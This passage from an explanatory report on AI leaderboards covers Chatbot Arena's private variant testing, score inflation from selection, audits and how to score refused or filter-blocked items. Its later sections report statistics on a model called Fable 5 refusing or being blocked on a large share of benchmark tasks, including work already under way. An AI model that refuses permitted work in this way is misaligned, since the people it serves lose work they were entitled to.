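A fixed list of benchmarks stops everyone, including the operator, from choosing tests after seeing the results. But lists become outdated, and each update leaves gaps in older models' results, as happened with the Artificial Analysis index. A fixed list also doesn't reveal whether developers trained for its tests, or whether models are weak in areas it doesn't cover.

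Neither rule stops a developer from testing many versions of a model and entering only the best. The best-documented case comes from Chatbot Arena, a leaderboard that collected every result itself.

### Chatbot Arena and Meta's 27 variants

Visitors to Chatbot Arena, now called Arena, type a prompt, see answers from two unnamed AI models and vote for the better one. Arena converts the votes into scores using the Bradley-Terry model, in which the chance that one AI model beats another depends on the difference between their scores. The Rasch model has the same form, but it uses the difference between a test-taker's ability and a test item's difficulty.

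Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025), in *The Leaderboard Illusion*, examined data on 2 million of these contests and 243 models. Several of the researchers worked at Cohere, which has models on the leaderboard. They found that some developers could test unreleased models under false names, see the scores and publish only the score they liked. By their count, Meta tested 27 private variants between January and March 2025, just before it released Llama 4, and Google tested ten in the same period. Meta had another 16 on the separate leaderboard for images. They found no private variants from academic labs. According to the paper's conference version, the developer with 27 variants published one, which took second place.

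Choosing the best of many scores inflates the result even if the variants are equally good. Suppose each score has an independent, bell-shaped error with the same standard error. The chance that all k errors are below x standard errors is Φ(x)ᵏ, which gives these averages for the highest one:

| Variants tested | Expected error of the best score, in standard errors |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.56 |
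| 10 | 1.54 |
| 27 | 2.00 |
| 50 | 2.25 |

If 27 variants are equally good, the highest score among them is expected to be about 2.0 standard errors above their true score. If each variant has a 5% chance of reaching a given high score by luck, there is a 75% chance that at least one of the 27 will reach it.

The inflation is smaller on an ordinary benchmark, because all the variants answer the same items and chance affects their scores in similar ways. If their scores have a correlation of ρ, the expected error is multiplied by √(1 − ρ). Yang and Chen measured this correlation for five versions of a small Qwen model on two benchmarks. It was 0.90 when they pooled all the items, but 0.46 for the average of the two benchmark scores, which is what a leaderboard would rank. The correlation was lower for the average because the average depends mostly on chance in the smaller benchmark, where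 the versions' answers were less alike. It rose to 0.92 when they allowed for chance in the choice of subjects on the larger benchmark, as well as in the choice of questions. At these correlations, the best of 27 variants would score between 0.6 and 1.5 standard errors too high.

### The experiments and the operator's reply

Singh and colleagues tested the effect on Arena. They entered two identical copies of Cohere's Aya-Vision-8B, which scored 1,069 and 1,052, with four other models ranked between them. Two different versions of the larger Aya-Vision-32B scored 1,097 and 1,059, with nine models between them.

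LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* correctly replied that the identical copies' confidence intervals overlapped. If the published margins of about 21 points are 95% intervals, each score has a standard error of about 11, and identical copies would differ by 12 points on average. The experiment shows how much chance variation could be exploited, but it isn't evidence of a fault in the scores.

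The operator also criticized a simulation in the paper. Singh and colleagues report a gain of about 100 points from ten variants in one place and about 50 points from 20 variants in another. These can't both be right, since more variants should give a larger gain. In a technical note, *Feedback on Figure 7*, the operator objects that the result depends on how much the simulated variants differ in quality, which the researchers chose. When the operator simulated identical models, it found a gain of about 11 points from 50 variants with 3,000 votes.

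Using the table above, an 11-point gain from 50 variants implies a standard error of about 4.9 points, so 27 variants would give a gain of about 10 points. With 1,000 votes, the minimum in Arena's current policy, the gain would be about 17 points, equivalent to winning 52% of votes against an equally good rival. This is much less than 100 points, but it can still change the order of models with similar scores.

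The note's distinction between luck and real differences is fair. If one variant is better than the others, helping its developer find it is useful, and users benefit when it is released. Real differences also reduce the inflation. Suppose the variants' true scores have a standard deviation of 10 points and the standard error is 5. The best of 27 would then score about 22 points above the average variant, and about 18 of those points would be real. Still, a rival that could enter only one model wouldn't get the same help in choosing.

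LMArena argues that new votes soon remove the inflation, but this depends on whether the old votes still count. If a model with 3,000 votes from private testing gets 2,000 more after release, pooling all the votes cuts a 10-point inflation to 6 points. Counting only the new votes removes it completely, but raises the standard error from 4.9 to about 6.

New votes can't help if the listed model isn't the one people can use. The leaderboard's operator wrote that Meta should have made it clearer that its Llama 4 entry was customised to appeal to human voters (statement reproduced in Willison, 2025). Private testing also gives developers prompts from users, which they can train on. When Singh and colleagues tested three variants instead of one, the share of prompts they collected rose from 5.9% to 19.4%.

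### Arena's policy since 2025

LMArena denied favouring large companies, saying that its testing policy had been public since March 2024 and that any developer could submit as many variants as capacity allowed. Pre-release testing was common. LMArena's *Celebrating Community Impact* counts more than 300 such tests alongside more than 400 public models.

In September 2025, according to Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* (2026), the site began to label an anonymously tested model's score "preliminary" until the model had received enough votes after its release. The current policy, Arena's *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, doesn't give the number of votes needed. The operator originally planned to require 2,000 votes, and to apply the rule only to developers that had tested more than ten models in parallel.

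Under Arena's current policy, nobody can stop the test of a public model once it begins, and Arena will publish the score whatever it is. A developer that lists a model shortly before release must confirm in writing that the listed and released versions are identical, and Arena removes the model if they differ. These rules would have caught the customised version of Llama 4.

Developers can still test several unreleased variants, get the results privately and withdraw any of them. Singh and colleagues had called for a ban on withdrawing scores and a published limit on private variants, such as three at a time. Arena's policy includes neither, but it does include a public list of retired models. They had also recommended this list, after finding that Arena had quietly stopped showing 205 models while officially listing only 47 as retired.

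### Registration, withdrawal and minimum coverage

A ban on withdrawal keeps every score public once a test begins. Developers may therefore stop submitting early versions for testing, since a poor result would stay public. The ban also doesn't prevent selection before submission, because a developer can compare variants on its own computers and enter only the best one.

If a ban would drive developers away, the operator can let them choose a variant using one set of votes or items and then score it on another. This prevents lucky results in the first set from inflating the score, and developers don't have to reveal the losing variants. The score is less precise, however, because halving the number of items used for it raises its standard error by about 40%.

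Under a registration rule, the developer files the exact model version, the settings, the benchmarks and a due date for the results before testing begins. If a score doesn't arrive, readers can see that the test was planned. This makes it harder for the developer to excuse the gap by saying it never meant to run the test, so readers have more reason to suspect a poor result and the developer has more reason to report. The operator can keep entries sealed until launch to protect unreleased products, though this adds administrative work. Developers can still privately run any benchmark with public questions without registering the test, so registration works best when the operator holds the questions.

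A minimum coverage rule keeps models with only a few flattering scores out of the ranking. It also excludes new models, models from small developers and models that can't be run on some of the tests. Developers can still withhold their worst results as long as they report the minimum number. Suppose a leaderboard requires 16 of 20 benchmarks and a model's scores follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 15 points. Leaving out the lowest four would raise the average of its reported scores by about 5 points. The operator can prevent this by specifying some benchmarks that must be reported for every model.

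### Random audits

An operator that can't run every test can run a random sample. Ebrahimi and Franceschetti (2026), in *Strategic Classification Has a Missing Lever*, worked out how often a decision-maker needs to check people's claims to deter cheating. Cheating doesn't pay when

pΔ ≥ D,

where p is the chance of getting caught, Δ is how much worse off a cheat is when caught than when successful, and D is the gain from cheating instead of taking the best honest option.

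In one example, earning a credential costs an applicant 0.6, inflating income costs 0.3 and overstating assets costs 0.2. Getting caught adds a cost of 2. If the chance of detection is 5%, overstating assets has the lowest expected cost, 0.3. At 40%, its expected cost rises to 1.0, so the applicant earns the credential instead. The switch comes at 20%, where the expected penalty equals D, the 0.4 difference in cost between earning the credential and overstating assets.

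The theory is about people who fake information, but the same inequality applies to a developer that hides a score. Under a renormalised average, model B gains 10 points by withholding its image result. If the operator only publishes the true score when it discovers this, Δ is also 10, and only certain detection deters the developer. If the operator also counts the benchmark as zero, B falls from 70 to 52.5 when caught, so Δ is 17.5 and the required chance of detection is 57%. If the operator removes the model for long enough that the developer values the loss at 100 points, a 10% chance is enough.

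Heavy penalties deter cheating with fewer audits, but they do more harm when the auditor is wrong. Ebrahimi and Franceschetti find that, when the harm of false accusations is counted, the best level of auditing is the minimum that deters cheating. They also find that a decision-maker that doesn't bear this harm prefers severe penalties and few audits, whereas a planner acting for everyone prefers milder penalties and more audits.

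False accusations are a serious risk. If an audit fills an empty cell with a low score, that doesn't show the developer had seen the score. A rerun can also differ from a published result for innocent reasons, as with the 10-point gap for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Operators should therefore penalize only false statements, such as a wrong count of variants or a claim that no test took place. In other cases, they should just publish what the audit finds. An audit may still miss private runs if the developer kept or shared no records of them.

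### Blocked, refused and failed items

Even when a model has a score on every benchmark, results for some items may be missing. How to treat these gaps depends partly on what the score is for. Artificial Analysis retries failed calls when it measures a model's intelligence. When it measures the reliability of the companies that host models, it counts their rate limits and time-outs as errors, according to its *Language Model API Performance Benchmarking Methodology*.

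For a ranking of models, this procedure would cover most cases:

| What happened | Rerun? | Treatment in the main score | Exclude for all models? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Failed connection, rate limit or server error | Yes, up to a fixed number of tries | No score until the run is complete | No |
| Time or length limit reached while the model was working | No | Failure | No |
| Model declined to answer | No | Abstention, under the benchmark's rule | No |
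| Provider's filter blocked the item | Once, to confirm the block | Failure, with any substitute's score shown separately | Only in an extra comparison |
| Faulty item or fault in the tester's software | Yes, after a repair | Depends on the rerun | Yes, if no repair is possible |

The operator should set time and rerun limits in advance and apply them to every model, because rerunning time-outs gives slow models extra attempts. For example, a model might get 50% of items right, get 20% wrong and time out on 30%, with the same probabilities on every attempt. Rerunning the time-outs once would raise its score from 50% to 65%, and unlimited reruns would raise it to 71%. Endor Labs, a security company, found that Fable 5 had more time-outs than any other system it had tested on its coding benchmark, which lowered the model's score.

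Current evaluators disagree most about filters. Artificial Analysis published a blended score for Fable 5, while Vals AI gives separate scores for Fable 5.1 with and without substitutes' help. Counting the assisted tasks as failures lowers the model's score from 85.02% to 79.03% on Terminal-Bench 2.1, a test of command-line work, and from 67.87% to 66.85% on the whole Vals Index. Readers who see only the small change in the index would miss that the SRE Bench score falls by more than half.

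The SRE Bench figures also show why an operator shouldn't leave blocked items out of the score. Fable 5.1 solved about 28 of the 67 tasks it did without help, or 42%, compared with 10.69% of all the tasks. If the operator excluded blocked items, a developer could raise its model's score by blocking tasks the model would fail. Counting blocks as failures removes that incentive and reflects what users get, but it doesn't measure what the model could do without the filter. For Fable 5.1, the worst-case bounds put that score between 11% and 85%.

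Excluding the blocked items for every model gives a fairer comparison of ability. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* reports that the Agents' Last Exam team did this after Fable 5 refused about 35% of the benchmark's long tasks. On the tasks that Fable 5 did alone, it scored 22.8% and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 23.8%. With the substitute's help on the rest, the scores were 22.0% and 24.0%. Exclusion works as an extra comparison, but if it were the main one, a single heavily filtered model could remove a third of the test for every model.

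A filter can also interrupt a model partway through a task. LatchBio, a biology software company, found that on most of its benchmarks, more than half of Fable 5.1's refusals came after the model had started its analysis, typically after four commands. The evaluator therefore needs to log when the block occurred and which model did each part of the task.

The date of the run matters too. After Anthropic re-released Fable 5 with a new cybersecurity filter, the model scored 54.8% on a software benchmark from Mercor, which tests AI models on professional work. That was about 10 points lower than in June. Arena restricted the model's scores on four leaderboards to votes from July 1 onwards, which keeps the two versions separate.

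### Records and what to print beside each rank

Nobody can audit a score or repeat a test without knowing how the test was run. Reuel and colleagues checked published results for basic settings, such as the prompt template and the limit on output length. At least one setting was missing for 96.5% of the combinations of model, benchmark and metric. When a developer and an outsider had both reported the same result, the outsiders' records contained 16.6% of these settings and the developers' contained none. The typical benchmark had 10.7% of the documentation the study looked for. Some of the missing information may exist outside the databases they used, but a reader would still have to find it.

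Full records belong in a public file, with a log of every item, its outcome and the number of tries. Beside each rank, a leaderboard should print at least the following, shown here for model B:

- Coverage: three of four benchmarks, with images missing.
- The source and date of each score: B's developer reported all three, and nobody has repeated them.
- The number of variants tested before this one: unknown.
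- Items lost within each benchmark, by cause: none reported.
- The rule for gaps: a renormalised average, which credits B with 70 on images.
- The rank under the main rule and under a harsher one: first, but second if the missing score counts as zero.
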